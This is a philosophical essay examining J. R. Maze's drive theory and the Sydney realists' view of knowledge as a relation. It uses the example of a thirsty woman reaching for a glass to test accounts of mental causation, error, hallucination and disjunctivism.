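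Lilian's thirst starts in the same way. She hasn't drunk anything since breakfast, her blood has become slightly more concentrated, and this excites cells in her brain. When she was a day old, this excitation could have done little more than make her suck and swallow. Since then she has learned that cups and glasses hold drinks, that water comes from taps, and how to move her hand to a thing she can see. What she does now depends on what she knows about the room. She can see that the glass to her left holds water, so her arm moves left. If she thought the glass held bleach, the same thirst would make her go to the tap.

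Knowledge continues to matter while she moves. If somebody shifts the glass, she sees this and her hand changes course. This is why Maze called cognition a special form of feedback. By cognition he meant that an animal recognises relevant facts. After drinking, she also learns something about what ended her thirst, which will affect what she reaches for next time.

Then the centre switches off. People and other animals stop drinking long before the water has diluted their blood, because signals from the mouth, throat and gut quieten the thirst cells first. A theory on which drives respond only to the present state of the blood is therefore too simple. Boag concedes that theories of this type, which Maze relied on, may be incomplete. But the cycle doesn't depend on which signal ends the excitation, as long as one does.

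One attraction of the theory is that it explains where a series of "why" questions should stop. Lilian climbs on a chair to reach a glass, takes the glass to the tap to fill it, and fills it so that she can drink. Why does she want to drink? Someone who explains actions by goals can only name a further goal or say that she just does. Maze can say that drinking is one of the inborn actions of a drive, and that any further explanation is a matter for physiology.

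The physiologist may not know. Maze (1983) thought that a modern version of Freud's theory was readily available but that identifying the brain structures involved remained a formidable problem. It has become less formidable for thirst than for most drives. Boag reports that neuroscientists now recognise drives of sexuality, hunger, thirst, pain reduction, sleep, fear, nurturance and "power-dominance". Maze had mocked the "will to power" as a useless concept, and it is hard to see how a drive for dominance differs from it unless someone can say what in the body excites the drive and what switches it off.

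The step from seeing the glass on the left to moving the arm left also needs more explanation. Mackay and Petocz, following Sharon Medlow, say that an animal's knowledge of its situation, combined with the state of a drive, causes it to act, without the animal choosing to act on its beliefs in order to satisfy that drive. This leaves the separate problem of how knowledge could be a cause if it is a relation and not a state of the brain.

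### Several knowers in one person

Maze held that drives know things, as Anderson had held that emotions do, whereas most people would say that the person does. He described each drive as "a knower and a doer" and, since everybody has more than one drive, concluded that everybody consists of several knowers.

In *Addressing Mental Plurality*, Boag (2005) defends this conclusion by pointing to mental conflict. People deceive themselves, and they can want something badly while also wanting to avoid it. After surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of a patient's brain, each half may respond to things the other hasn't seen. Boag thinks only a theory with several knowers can make sense of such facts.

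However, a psychologist who can add another knower whenever someone behaves oddly can explain anything. Boag sets three requirements to guard against this.

1. A knower must have properties of its own, so that we can say what it is without mentioning what it knows or wants.
2. The theory must explain how the knower is connected with both cognition and motivation.
3. The theory must give a plausible account of how such knowers came to exist.

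The philosopher David Pears also divided the mind into parts to explain irrational behaviour, but Boag argues that Pears never said what the parts were like in themselves. Drives avoid this problem because they have physiological sources, are linked to the senses, and evolved.

Maze also had to show that he wasn't putting little people in the head, since he and his colleagues had accused others of doing so. He pointed out that a drive is much simpler than a person. It has only one motive, knows only part of what the whole person knows and has no inner conflicts. It can't restrain itself any more than a running motor can, so if it stops early, something else must have stopped it, often another drive. What Freud called the ego is then just a shifting alliance of drives, mainly those that a child's parents approve of, which restrain the others, and no separate self directs the drives. According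 to Boag, people feel that they are a single self because all their drives work through one body and one set of senses. He compares the belief in a unified self to the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

The argument from conflict is weaker than it looks. If wanting is a relation, one person can want two things that she can't have together, just as one man can promise the same car to two buyers. Boag's objection to this kind of account is that a desire needs a desirer with properties of its own. But Lilian has plenty, and as a whole she meets his three requirements about as well as her thirst does. One mechanism in her may well make her arm reach for a drink while another holds it back, but it doesn't follow that either mechanism knows anything. Patients with divided brains are a better case for the argument, but surgery has separated the halves of their brains, not their drives.

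Knowledge also passes too easily from one drive to another for each drive to be a separate knower. If Lilian learned where a friend's kitchen is while looking for a drink, she will also go straight there when she is hungry or smells burning. If her thirst did the learning, it is odd that her hunger and fear also know the way. Boag describes a shared pool of beliefs, which solves this problem but leaves the separate knowers with little role. The drive theory would lose very little if Maze's followers said that the person knows and that the drives affect how she acts on what she knows.

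### Whether stored information brings representations back

Maze wrote that each drive "accumulates information and misinformation" about where to find what it needs and how to get it. That sounds very much like a store of representations, which he said could not exist.

His followers can still appeal to the difference between knowing something and having a brain in a suitable state to know it. On this view, saying that a drive has accumulated information means that experience has altered its mechanism, so that the animal now responds to situations that once would not have affected it. Similarly, a locksmith who files a key to fit a lock changes the key's shape to suit the lock, but doesn't put a statement about the lock into the key.

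This is a fair answer for simple habits but less convincing for animals finding their way about. A thesis from the California Institute of Technology, *Innate Navigation*, describes mice that could move freely between their home cage and a complicated maze. Only one of 64 similar places in the maze supplied water, and mice that were short of water quickly learned which one it was. They also knew the way home immediately, so they can't have learned it by trying different turns and finding which ones ended their thirst. Unless mice are born with some general trick for getting out of tunnels, their brains must have kept a record of where they had gone. If so, parts of that record corresponded to parts of the maze, and the record guided the mice because of that correspondence. Many psychologists would call it a map, and a map is a representation even if nothing inside the mouse reads it.

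Maze's followers might reply that the mouse uses this map without knowing it, and that what it knows is the way home. That is true, and it defends their claim that we know situations and not representations of them, but not the claim that representations play no part in guiding behaviour.

The word "misinformation" is harder to defend because it implies that the altered brain has got something wrong. A badly filed key doesn't fit the lock, but it isn't mistaken about the lock. A theorist who believes in representations can say that the brain represents water as being where there isn't any. Maze would have to find the mistake in the animal's relation to its surroundings, which raises the further problem of how a relation can be mistaken.

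### Planning ahead

For more than half a century, most psychologists have preferred theories in which people have psychological needs that are independent of the body's, and a self that weighs up options and chooses. Supporters of these cognitive theories of motivation object that drives can't explain reasoning, forethought or intention. Glenn Newbery, whose defence of drives Mackay and Petocz describe, replied that drives work through thought, because an animal that perceives and reasons about its surroundings is more likely to get what it needs. He added that his opponents couldn't explain how thought causes behaviour, since they relied on a chooser whose choices had no causes. That is a reasonable complaint about some of them, but a cognitive theorist could say that weighing up options is a brain process with causes like any other.

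One of Maze's examples is a woman signing a contract. All we can see is her hand moving a pen across the paper. When we say she is signing, we imply that she is making those marks because she believes they will commit her to something. Suppose the contract is for her first house. Maze's theory can easily supply drives that a house might serve, such as those concerned with safety or with looking after children, and Boag says that several drives may contribute to a single action. It is harder to explain how she learned to sign. She has never bought a house, so she can't have discovered that signing this sort of paper ends any excitation, and it may not end any for months.

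Maze could appeal to his view that reasoning is seeing that one situation must hold if others do. The woman knows what contracts do and what houses are for, and she sees what will follow if she signs. That seems right, and it lets the theory cover new and long-planned actions. But then what she knows and can work out explains most of why she signs this contract and not another, and the drive cycle explains rather little.

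Another objection comes from experiments in which animals remain active although all their drives are apparently satisfied. In Maze's theory, satisfying a drive ends the excitation that produces movement, so an animal with no unsatisfied drives should be inactive. But the mice in the maze that had free access to food and water still spent a good deal of their time exploring, and explored efficiently.

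Newbery answered that a drive can still operate after it has been satisfied. Someone who has just finished a large meal and hears that there will be a food shortage may go out and stock up. Her hunger is satisfied, but the hunger drive still makes her sensitive to news about food. This amendment is sensible, but it changes the account more than it seems to. In the original cycle, excitation starts the movement and knowledge directs it. Here the news started the movement, since she was sitting comfortably until she heard it. Newbery can't say that she moved because she was hungry, though he can still say that the news would have had no effect on a creature without a hunger drive.

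The amendment also makes the theory harder to test. If drives can be satisfied and still produce behaviour, a psychologist can attribute almost any action to one of them. Boag sees this danger in Freud's death instinct, which Freud defined by its aim and not by any source in the body. Without evidence of such a source, we cannot tell whether an outburst comes from a basic drive to attack or from the frustration of some other drive.

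Newbery suggested identifying the basic drives by asking which kinds of behaviour are necessary for an animal to survive or its species to continue. He added that whether a need has led to a complicated drive depends on how hard the needed thing is to get. The need for air presumably has not, because our ancestors rarely had to look for it. This is a good way to decide where to look for drives, but it identifies them by what they achieve, and by Maze's own standard someone still has to find the mechanism. Until someone finds out what makes a well-fed mouse start and stop exploring, saying that its satisfied drives are still operating explains little more than saying that mice like to explore.

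## How a relation between organism and world could be a cause

On Maze's theory, thirst sets Lilian moving, and her knowledge of where the water is directs her arm. Thirst is a process in her brain, so it is easy to see how it could move her. Her knowledge, on this theory, is a relation between her and the water's being in the glass, and it is harder to see how a relation could direct her arm.

### Maze's relational properties

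Maze agreed with the materialist philosophers of his time that brain processes produce behaviour. *The meaning of behaviour* calls these processes "non-intentional", meaning that they are not in themselves about anything. But Maze also thought that what people know affects what they do, and to account for this he appealed to the brain's "relational properties". A relational property is one that a thing is supposed to have because of its relation to something else, like being an uncle or being north of Paris. On this proposal, Lilian's brain has its electrical and chemical properties, and also the property of being related to the water as a knower is to what she knows.

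Sharon Medlow rejected this answer in *A Realist Account of Mental Causation*, a chapter that Mackay and Petocz summarise. She argued that there are no relational properties. A ball's being round doesn't imply that anything else exists, but nobody can be an uncle without a niece or nephew. By her reasoning, being an uncle is a situation that involves other people, not a property of the man. Similarly, Lilian's knowing about the water is a situation that involves both her brain and the glass. Maze had treated it as a state of her brain, the same mistake that he and Anderson often found in other people's work.

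Maze could have replied that this dispute is about the word "property", which many philosophers use for anything that is true of a thing. Medlow's other objection doesn't depend on how the word is used. Nearly everyone assumes that a thing has its effects because of what it is like in itself. A man in London becomes an uncle the moment his sister gives birth in Perth, but his behaviour doesn't change until someone tells him. If Lilian's brain has both electrical properties and a relational one, it seems natural to suppose that the electrical ones move her arm and the relational one does nothing. This is epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states are by-products of brain processes and have no effects of their own, which Maze had particularly wanted to avoid. Newbery agreed with Medlow on this point.

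Psychologists who believe in representations have the same difficulty, so it is no reason to prefer their theories to Medlow's. *How mind might matter* discusses it as the "content causation problem", a name given by the philosopher Gerard O'Brien.

### Causes that reach beyond the point of contact

Medlow thought Maze was wrong to look for the whole cause inside the brain. She proposed that the cause is the entire situation of Lilian's knowing that there is water in the glass, which extends from the glass to Lilian's brain. This seems to break the rule that causes act only on what is next to them, which Medlow called the "locality assumption". Crane (1992), in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, raised this worry about his own thoughts of Chicago. It seemed to him that "nothing short of magic" could make his relation to that city immediately responsible for what he did in London. His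 solution was that a belief must involve features inside the believer, "local causal surrogates", that act as causes in place of whatever the belief is about.

Medlow thought she could do without surrogates. She accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that a cause must be next to its effect in space and time. But causes take up room and last for a while, and only part of a cause ever touches the thing it affects. When someone throws a brick through a window, only one surface of the brick hits the pane, but the brick's other properties and its speed matter too. In Lilian's case, the situation of her knowing about the water touches her arm only where her nerves meet the muscle. If the brick is a good guide, the rest of the situation may still contribute.

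Relations are often causes in ordinary life. Mackay and Petocz point out that a horse's standing a metre behind a wall can affect what a jockey sees. The jockey could see the same horse if it stood beside the wall, so their arrangement is what hides it. The Moon causes a solar eclipse by being between the Earth and the Sun. So there is no general reason a relation couldn't move Lilian's arm. The question is whether her relation to the water is more like the position of the Moon or more like being an uncle.

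Medlow also thought that psychologists had never said clearly what behaviour is. Suppose Lilian knocks over a salt cellar while reaching for the glass. The same movement spills the salt and brings her hand to the glass, but spilling the salt is an accident. Medlow held that we can tell the two apart only if we define behaviour as movement guided by an organism's beliefs about what the movement will bring about. Maze had said much the same about the woman signing a contract. On this definition, Lilian's behaviour begins outside her with the glass, passes through her nervous system, and ends outside her with the glass in her hand.

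Philosophers outside Sydney have reached similar definitions. Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, holds that an action is the result of a causal process that adapts its results to whatever is rational in the circumstances. *Narrow Content and Wide Psychology* treats behaviour as a process that includes its cognitive causes, and Dretske also thought of behaviour as a process. The definition is sensible, but it can't by itself show that knowledge causes anything. If knowledge is part of behaviour, it can't also cause that behaviour as a whole, since the Sydney realists insist that a cause must be independent of its effect. Medlow has to say that knowledge causes the movements, which leaves the original problem of explaining how it could.

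She completed her account with a view of causation that goes back to Anderson, whose realism, according to Mackay and Petocz, shaped Mackie's influential work on causation. Petocz and Mackay (2013) list this view among the seven themes of their approach in *Unifying psychology through situational realism*. It holds that causation relates three things rather than two. A brings about B within a causal field C, which consists of the standing conditions in which A has that effect. For example, a cigarette end that burns down a barn in a dry August would go out in a wet one.

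Lilian's thirst, the light in the room and the healthy nerves in her arm all belong to the causal field. Within that field, her noticing the water in the glass causes her to reach for it. If she had instead had the glass in view all morning and become thirsty at noon, it would be more natural to call her thirst the cause and to put her knowledge of the water in the field. The account can allow this, because what we pick out as the cause depends partly on what we want to explain.

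The causal field accounts well for the two cats that see the same fish when only one of them is hungry. But not everything that is true at the time belongs in the field. In the case of the fire, the dry straw belongs in it but the colour of the barn door doesn't. Medlow still has to show that Lilian's relation to the water belongs in the causal field, as the straw does.

### What the water adds

Dretske also used a brick, in a remark that *It Is What You Think* quotes. He worried that his inner states being beliefs and desires might explain what he does no better than a brick's having come from a factory in Hoboken explains why it broke a window. Coming from Hoboken is a relation between the brick and a city in New Jersey. It includes far more than the surface that hits the pane, but it does nothing to the glass. So even if causes are always bigger than their points of contact, we still need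 a way to tell which facts beyond the point of contact make a difference.

When a brick hits a window end first, the back of the brick helps to break the glass by pushing on the part in front of it. Suppose the brick weighs three kilograms and is moving at ten metres a second. Its momentum is 30 kilogram-metres a second, and the front millimetre, the only part near the pane at impact, has about half a per cent of that. When the pane starts to slow the front of the brick, the layers behind keep pressing it forward, and the glass gives way. A slice of brick a millimetre thick, thrown at the same speed, would probably bounce off or crumble.

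The water doesn't contribute to Lilian's movement like this. The light that prompted the signal from her brain left the glass roughly a tenth of a second or more before the signal reached her arm muscles. If the water vanished just as the signal arrived, her arm would still start to move. Given the state of her brain and nerves at that moment, the water adds nothing to the start of the movement. It affected the movement earlier, by affecting her eyes.

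The water is therefore more like the person who threw the brick than like the back of the brick. The thrower broke the window, even though we can work out whether it will break from the brick's mass and speed at impact, without knowing anything about the thrower. An early cause is still a cause when it works through later ones. The water likewise causes Lilian's reaching, though the brick comparison wrongly suggests that it acts alongside her brain at the last moment.

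Medlow could keep her account and change the comparison. She described the cause as the brick's having been thrown. A throw is a process that begins with someone's arm and ends at the pane. We say the throw broke the window, and we still say so after learning that the brick's speed at impact was enough to break it. If Lilian's knowing about the water is also a process, one that begins at the glass and ends in her brain, it can cause her to reach just as a throw can break a window.

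The new comparison shows that the water is a cause, but not yet that the relation is one. A throw breaks a window by giving the brick a certain speed, and a catapult that gave it the same speed would also have broken the window. Likewise, if the process that begins at the glass moves Lilian's arm only by putting her brain into a certain state, anything else that put her brain into that state would have moved her arm in the same way. Medlow needs a reason to say that the whole of Lilian's knowing moved her, not just the last part.

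### Leaving out the neural detail

Critics have often complained that accounts like Medlow's include too little about the brain. She replied that by studying the brain we learn about only one of the two things that knowing relates, so we can't find out that way how knowing causes anything. She added that elsewhere, too, we have explained an effect once we know which kinds of event reliably bring about effects of that kind, and in which causal fields.

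She is right that a causal explanation can leave out the mechanism. People knew that a spark could set fire to dry straw long before chemists understood burning. If someone asks why Lilian reached to her left, "she saw a glass of water there" is usually a better answer than a list of the nerve cells that fired, because the list would leave out the glass.

But the missing detail may not matter to someone who doubts that Lilian's relation to the water makes any further difference once the state of her brain is given. Reliability can't settle that doubt, because quarters reliably release drinks from Dretske's vending machine, which doesn't respond to their being quarters. By Medlow's standard, putting in a quarter explains the drink, and in an everyday sense it does. Medlow identifies what explains Lilian's reaching in the surroundings she lives in, but that leaves open what the relation adds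 to the state of her brain.

### Things in view and things out of reach

Medlow's account looks stronger if we consider the whole movement instead of its first moment. Lilian keeps seeing the glass as she reaches for it, and a friend may slide it along the table while her arm is moving, so her brain state at the start doesn't settle where her hand will finish. To predict the path of her hand, we need to know both that initial brain state and where the glass is at each moment. Here the glass does resemble the back of the brick, since it goes on contributing while the effect takes place.

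A critic can object that, at any instant, the nerve signals already on their way are enough to produce the next small part of the movement, so the glass can affect only later parts. That is correct, but it doesn't make the glass redundant to the movement as a whole, which is what psychologists usually want to explain. A more awkward problem for Medlow is that the position of the glass steers Lilian's hand, while the water in it does little until she feels its weight or drinks it. So it is easier to see how her knowing that the glass is on her left could be a cause than how her knowing that it holds water could.

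People who believe in inner cognitive structures can also explain this kind of guidance. Sterrett (1999), in *How Beliefs Make a Difference*, builds on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's theory that perceivers have "anticipatory schemata", which direct exploration and change as it proceeds. Neisser wanted to keep what was right in Gibson's account of perception without giving up cognitive structures. On his theory too, Lilian's hand would follow a moving glass.

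Many beliefs are about things out of sight. Suppose Lilian saw a jug of water in the fridge this morning, and at noon she goes to the kitchen for it. If someone has since taken the jug into the garden, she won't discover her mistake until she opens the fridge.

Tonneau (2011), in *Holt's Realism*, offers a reply that Medlow could borrow. He wants to revive the ideas of E. B. Holt, one of the New Realists, and he discusses memory experiments in which an animal sees a stimulus, the stimulus is removed, and a few seconds later the animal has to make a choice that depends on what it saw. If the delay isn't too long, animals do better than chance. The usual explanation is that an inner representation of the stimulus guides the choice, but Tonneau prefers to say that the past stimulus itself does. He accepts that the stimulus must leave a lasting change in the nervous system, but he compares this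 to the fence between him and his neighbour Jim, which nobody takes to be his neighbour. Since the stimulus causes the change and the change causes the choice, the stimulus also causes the choice, and naming one as a cause doesn't rule out the other.

The jug's being in the fridge this morning can therefore be a cause of Lilian's walk at noon. But it is a cause in the way the thrower was, because it affects her walk only through the trace it left in her. Other early events also affected her walk through that trace, such as her flatmate's filling the jug, which she may know nothing about. So something can be an early cause of what she does without being what she remembers.

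Beliefs about the future are harder still. A man who gets up because his train leaves at seven is acting on a departure that hasn't happened yet and so can't have affected him. A timetable did affect him, but he is getting up to catch the train, so it doesn't help a realist to say that the timetable is what he knows about. Something like Crane's local surrogates looks hard to avoid here. Medlow's account works best when people are dealing with things in front of them, which can keep changing what they do. It fits this case badly because the departure, one of the things the man's belief is supposed to relate, plays no part in getting him out of bed.

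## How a false belief can guide behaviour

The man who gets up to catch the seven o'clock train is right that there will be one. If the railway had cancelled it overnight and he hadn't heard, he would have got up just as early and walked to the station just as fast, even though there would have been no departure, past or future, for his belief to relate him to.

Lilian can make a similar mistake. On Monday she knows there is water in her glass and reaches for it. On Tuesday her flatmate has secretly replaced the water with gin. Lilian is just as thirsty, still believes there is water in the glass, and reaches in the same way. For relational externalists, her belief on Monday was a relation between her and a situation, the water's being in the glass. On Tuesday there is no such situation. Chew (2016), in *A direct realist understanding of memory errors*, reports the question critics ask: if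 knowing is a direct relation to an object, what is the object when we are in error?

Applied to causes, the objection goes like this.

1. On Tuesday there is no water in the glass, so no relation between Lilian and the water's being in the glass can make her reach.
2. Whatever makes her reach on Tuesday also makes her reach on Monday.
3. So on Monday, too, something other than that relation makes her reach.

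The glass is there on both days, so it could be part of what makes her reach. But someone who hallucinates a glass may also reach, and that case seems to share only a brain state with the other two.

Maze and Michell could reply that Lilian's reaching has different causes on the two days, just as a brick might break a window one day and a hailstone the next. Or they could look for something real that her belief still relates her to on Tuesday.

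### Error as a failure to know

They could not say that on Tuesday Lilian knows an unreal situation in which the water is still in the glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson held that there is only one way of being, so something either is the case or isn't.

Michell proposed instead that a person in error has failed to know something. She has ignored some facts, or something has inhibited her from knowing them, perhaps because she has a motive for not knowing. As a result, she appears to be perceiving a situation that doesn't exist.

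This works quite well for Tuesday's reach. Lilian knows that there is a glass on her left, that it holds a clear liquid, and that she poured water into it an hour ago. These situations are all real, and together with her thirst they are enough to make her reach, as long as she doesn't know about the gin. Her ignorance doesn't move her arm, but it matters because she lacks knowledge that would have changed what she did, just as a family who sleep through a fire lack a working smoke alarm. In Anderson's terms, the ignorance belongs to the causal field.

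In a similar case, someone has moved a jug from the fridge to the garden. Lilian correctly remembers that it was in the fridge this morning, but she doesn't know it is gone.

But a guest who has just walked in doesn't know that there is gin in the glass either. He has no idea what is in it, so he sniffs it before he drinks. Only Lilian is mistaken, so Michell's proposal needs something more to distinguish error from simple ignorance.

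### Rantzen's second failure

Andy Rantzen, who belongs to the same tradition, tried to supply this. As Mackay and Petocz describe his theory, a person makes an error of omission when she misses a fact, which can happen in three ways. She may have no opportunity to learn it, as when the gin bottle is shut in a cupboard. She may be unable to learn it, as when a cold stops her from smelling the gin. Or something may inhibit her from learning it. Galloway's *Direct realism and the analysis of perceptual error* (2000) also explains perceptual error by lack of opportunity and lack of ability.

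Rantzen argued that a person with a false belief has made two errors of omission. She has failed to know a fact, and she has also failed to know that she doesn't know it. Her belief looks like an error of commission because she seems to have got something wrong, not merely missed something. The guest knows that he doesn't know what is in the glass, so he sniffs it, whereas Lilian drinks because she is unaware that she doesn't know.

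This accounts for the guest but not for the woman upstairs, who has never heard of Lilian's glass. She doesn't know that it holds gin, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know, but she has no false belief about it.

Rantzen could restrict his theory to people who are dealing with the glass, but it still wouldn't explain why they act differently. Suppose three friends are looking at the glass of gin. One mistakes the gin for water and reaches for it, another mistakes it for bleach and moves it away from a child, and the third mistakes it for vinegar and pours it on her chips. All three have failed to know that it is gin and failed to notice that failure, so what they share can't account for the differences in their behaviour.

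Realists therefore have to appeal to what else each friend knows. The one who thinks it is bleach may have seen the flatmate cleaning the sink, and may know that she keeps bleach in odd containers. Mistakes often seem to come about this way, and the realists' best account of them is that a false belief consists of real but incomplete knowledge, which guides behaviour. This account has a problem if two friends know the same facts and still take the liquid for different things. The difference between them would then seem to lie in how their brains respond to those facts, and this inner difference would explain why only one of them reaches for a drink.

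Michell's suggestion of a motive can help with some cases. A man who has given up alcohol might fail to notice the smell of gin in a glass he longs to empty. But anything in him that stops him from noticing the smell must, it seems, first have recognised it as gin. Boag, in *Psychoanalysis, self-deception, and the problem of teleology*, calls this the problem of "knowing in order not to know". Maze could say that one of the man's drives knows about the gin and keeps the others from knowing, but this relies on the doubtful idea that each drive is a separate knower.

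A simpler answer draws on *Real self-deception*, where Mele (1997) argues that people make self-deception needlessly puzzling by modelling it on one person deceiving another, where the deceiver intends to deceive and doesn't believe what he says. The man's longing might hold his attention on the cool, full glass and away from the smell, without any part of him having recognised the gin. Michell could then explain motivated errors without positing extra knowers within the person. But Lilian has no reason to avoid knowing about the gin, and most everyday mistakes are like hers.

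### A glass that isn't there

Hallucinations are harder for Michell to explain. Suppose a man with a high fever hallucinates a glass of water on his empty bedside table and reaches for it. He has failed to know that the table is empty, but so has his wife, who is asleep beside him and isn't reaching for anything. This failure alone therefore doesn't explain why he reaches.

His hand goes to a particular spot and opens to about the width of a glass. Nothing on this table guides it, whereas a real glass guided Lilian's hand on Tuesday, whatever was in the glass. A realist could say that he usually keeps a glass there and remembers its place and size. In that case, earlier glasses helped cause his reaching, just as the jug's being in the fridge this morning helped cause Lilian's walk to the kitchen. But he has remembered those glasses every night this week, and he is reaching now because of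 what the fever is doing to his brain.

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have lost much of their sight, hallucinate patterns, faces or small figures, but usually know that these aren't there. They don't reach for them, so Michell has no behaviour to explain. But if someone can know that a chair is empty and still see a figure in it, seeing the figure can't consist in failing to know that the chair is empty.

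### A substance that never was

False theories can guide behaviour for years, and even guide it well. For much of the eighteenth century, most chemists believed that things burn by giving off a substance called phlogiston. Roasting a metal turned it into a powder, called a calx, which they took to be the metal without its phlogiston. To get the metal back, they heated the calx with charcoal, which they thought was full of phlogiston because it burns away almost completely. This works because the calx is actually the metal combined with oxygen, and the charcoal removes the oxygen.

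In the early 1780s Joseph Priestley suspected that hydrogen was phlogiston, so he heated a calx of lead in hydrogen to see whether the calx would absorb it. Most of the hydrogen disappeared and lead appeared, as he had hoped. In fact, the hydrogen had combined with the oxygen in the calx to make water.

Priestley's belief about phlogiston explains why he heated lead calx in hydrogen. His ignorance of what was happening to the oxygen doesn't explain it, because nearly everyone else alive shared that ignorance and didn't do the experiment.

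A realist can explain much of the success of Priestley's experiment by what he did know. He knew that charcoal turns a calx back into metal, and that charcoal and hydrogen both burn readily. The two are alike in that both combine with oxygen, and he had noticed the resemblance even though he misunderstood it. This knowledge explains the experiment's success better than his belief in phlogiston does.

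But it doesn't cover everything that belief in phlogiston led chemists to do. Metals gain weight when they turn into a calx, which is hard to explain if they are losing a substance, and some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. They said this because they believed that something was leaving the metal. Nothing was leaving it, so they could not have known that something was, and merely failing to know about oxygen would not have led anyone to invent a substance with negative weight.

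Priestley was still defending phlogiston when he died in 1804. In his work on psychological measurement, Michell argued that a science becomes pathological when its practitioners both accept a false hypothesis and refuse to test it. A similar refusal, perhaps a motivated one, might explain why a chemist holds on to a false theory, but it would not explain why the theory leads him to try hydrogen.

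### Representations and Maze's counter-charge

Representationalists have a much simpler account of error. On both Monday and Tuesday, a state of Lilian's brain represents the glass as holding water and moves her arm, though the representation is true only on Monday. An inner item can represent something that doesn't exist, just as an old map can show a bridge that has fallen down, so the cases of the feverish man and Priestley present no special difficulty.

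It is hard for representationalists to explain how such a state can be wrong. If it stood for whatever sets it off, then on Tuesday it would stand for gin, and Lilian would have made no mistake. Fodor answered that gin sets off the state only because water does. If water could not set it off, gin, which merely looks like water, could not either, but water would still set it off if gin did not. Millikan would say that the state stands for water because acting on it helped our ancestors when there was water. Philosophers still dispute both answers, but either would allow a state to be set off by one thing and stand for another.

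Maze countered that representationalists can't account for error either, since people who knew only representations could never check one against the facts. Mackay and Petocz add that such people could only compare representations with one another. Truth would then be no more than consistency between representations, and two people who disagreed could both be right. Nobody could check even the claim that all knowledge is indirect, because that claim would also be a representation.

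This confuses what makes a belief false with how anyone finds out that it is. The gin makes Lilian's belief false whether or not she ever learns about it, so representationalists don't need to redefine truth as consistency. To find out, she has to take a sip. The burning in her throat conflicts with her belief, but she can't tell from the conflict alone which to trust, and she may briefly wonder whether she has a sore throat. She gives up the belief because she has learned that taste is a better guide than sight to what is in a glass. Maze would say that this lesson, too, is only a representation. But tasting the gin can correct her belief because the gin acts on her tongue whether or not anyone calls her knowledge of it direct.

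Realism gives Lilian no way to avoid the sip. If Rantzen is right, a mistaken person doesn't know that she has failed to know, so she can't discover her mistake just by thinking about it. Representationalists better explain what moves her arm on Tuesday, but they still have to show that the content of her brain state helps to move it, and not only the state's electrical and chemical properties.

### Russell's several objects

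From about 1910 to 1913, Bertrand Russell defended a way to treat belief as a relation without positing unreal situations. His example was Othello, who wrongly believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. If this belief related Othello to a single thing, Desdemona's love for Cassio, he could not have it, because there is no such love. Russell proposed that the belief relates Othello to Desdemona, to loving and to Cassio as separate things, all of which exist. The belief would be true if these things were combined in the world as Othello believes they are, and it is false because they aren't.

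On this theory, Lilian's belief relates her to the same three things on both days: the glass, water and the relation of containing. Russell would therefore reject the claim that the missing situation leaves her with nothing to be related to on Tuesday, and he could agree that her reaching has the same cause on both days.

Anderson's followers could accept this only by giving up their view that nobody can know a thing on its own, outside any situation. Russell also needed to explain what makes "Desdemona loves Cassio" and "Cassio loves Desdemona" different beliefs, since both involve the same three items. In 1913 his student Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that the theory must show why nobody can judge nonsense. Nothing in a list of separate items prevents Lilian from combining them into something like "contains waters the glass". Russell abandoned the book he was writing and later gave up the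 theory.

Russell designed his theory to explain truth and falsehood, and it helps less with explaining movement. Of the three things that Lilian's belief relates her to on Tuesday, the glass guides her hand. But she could be related to all three and merely wonder whether the glass contained water, or believe that it didn't. She reaches because she takes the glass to contain water. On Tuesday nothing outside her combines the three things in that way, so the combining has to happen in her, and presumably it does on Monday as well.

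### Disjunctivism

Other philosophers have argued that knowing and merely seeming to know share no mental core. Their view is called disjunctivism because they use an "either ... or" statement (a disjunction) to explain how things look to someone. In their *Introduction* to a book of essays on the view, Haddock and Macpherson warn that its defenders have quite different aims.

Paul Snowdon's version is about what experiences are. When it looks to a man as if there is a pig in front of him, either something there looks to him to be a pig, or it merely seems to him as if something does. His experience involves the pig itself if he sees one, but is independent of his surroundings if he is hallucinating. In the paper that introduced this theory, Snowdon argued that if it is true, seeing a pig can't consist in the pig's causing an experience that one could have had without it. He didn't try to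 prove the theory itself.

Rantzen similarly held that misperceiving is a different process from perceiving. But Snowdon makes the pig part of the nature of the man's experience, and Anderson thought that one thing is never part of another's nature. Maze and Michell could use Snowdon's idea only if they said that seeing the pig is a relation between the man and the pig, not a state of the man.

Snowdon's version suits the feverish man better than Lilian, because she sees a real glass on Tuesday. John McDowell's version applies to her more easily, but it is about reasons. Many philosophers think that because Lilian could be deceived, the best reason she can have for believing that there is water in the glass is that it looks that way, which is true on both days. McDowell calls this the "highest common factor" conception and rejects it. On his view, if Lilian sees on Monday that there is water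 in the glass, she has a reason she lacks on Tuesday, one that guarantees her belief is true because she could not see that there was water unless there was.

McDowell doesn't claim that this difference affects how anyone moves. In one of his examples, someone looks at a real tomato in a place full of fake tomatoes that look the same from the front. McDowell doesn't count him as seeing that it is a tomato. If nearly every other glass on Monday's table had held gin, Lilian would likewise not have seen that hers held water, but she would still have picked it up in the same way.

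Philosophers have long used another argument, a causal one, against direct realism. Suppose that a surgeon stimulates a man's brain exactly as light from a glass of water would. The same immediate cause should have the same immediate effect, so whatever the stimulation produces in him should also be present when he really sees a glass. If that effect is enough to make him reach for a glass that isn't there, it should also be enough to make him reach for a real one.

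Disjunctivists can answer that seeing includes the glass at the beginning of the causal chain, so it isn't an effect produced at the end. The man can therefore be in the same brain state in both cases but be seeing in only one, just as a surgeon's copy of a mosquito bite can match a real bite without being one. Griffiths (2016), in *An argument against the conjunction of direct realism and the standard causal picture*, thinks philosophers have dismissed this problem too lightly, and argues that if perception is an ordinary causal process, it can't be direct awareness of an object that exists whether or not anyone perceives it. The disjunctivists' answer seems good enough to show that seeing and hallucinating may be different. But the movement of the man's arm is certainly an effect at the end of the chain, and the same nerve signals produce it in both cases.

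M. G. F. Martin, another disjunctivist, accepts that whatever the surgeon produces is also present in someone who sees a glass. But he describes it only as a condition that the man can't tell apart from seeing a glass. On his view, we understand why this condition would make someone reach only because we know what people do when they see a glass, so the hallucination's power to explain the reaching depends on that of real seeing. This is a plausible account of how we make sense of the man. It doesn't follow that his brain state's power to move his arm also depends on that of real seeing, since it depends on his nerves and muscles.

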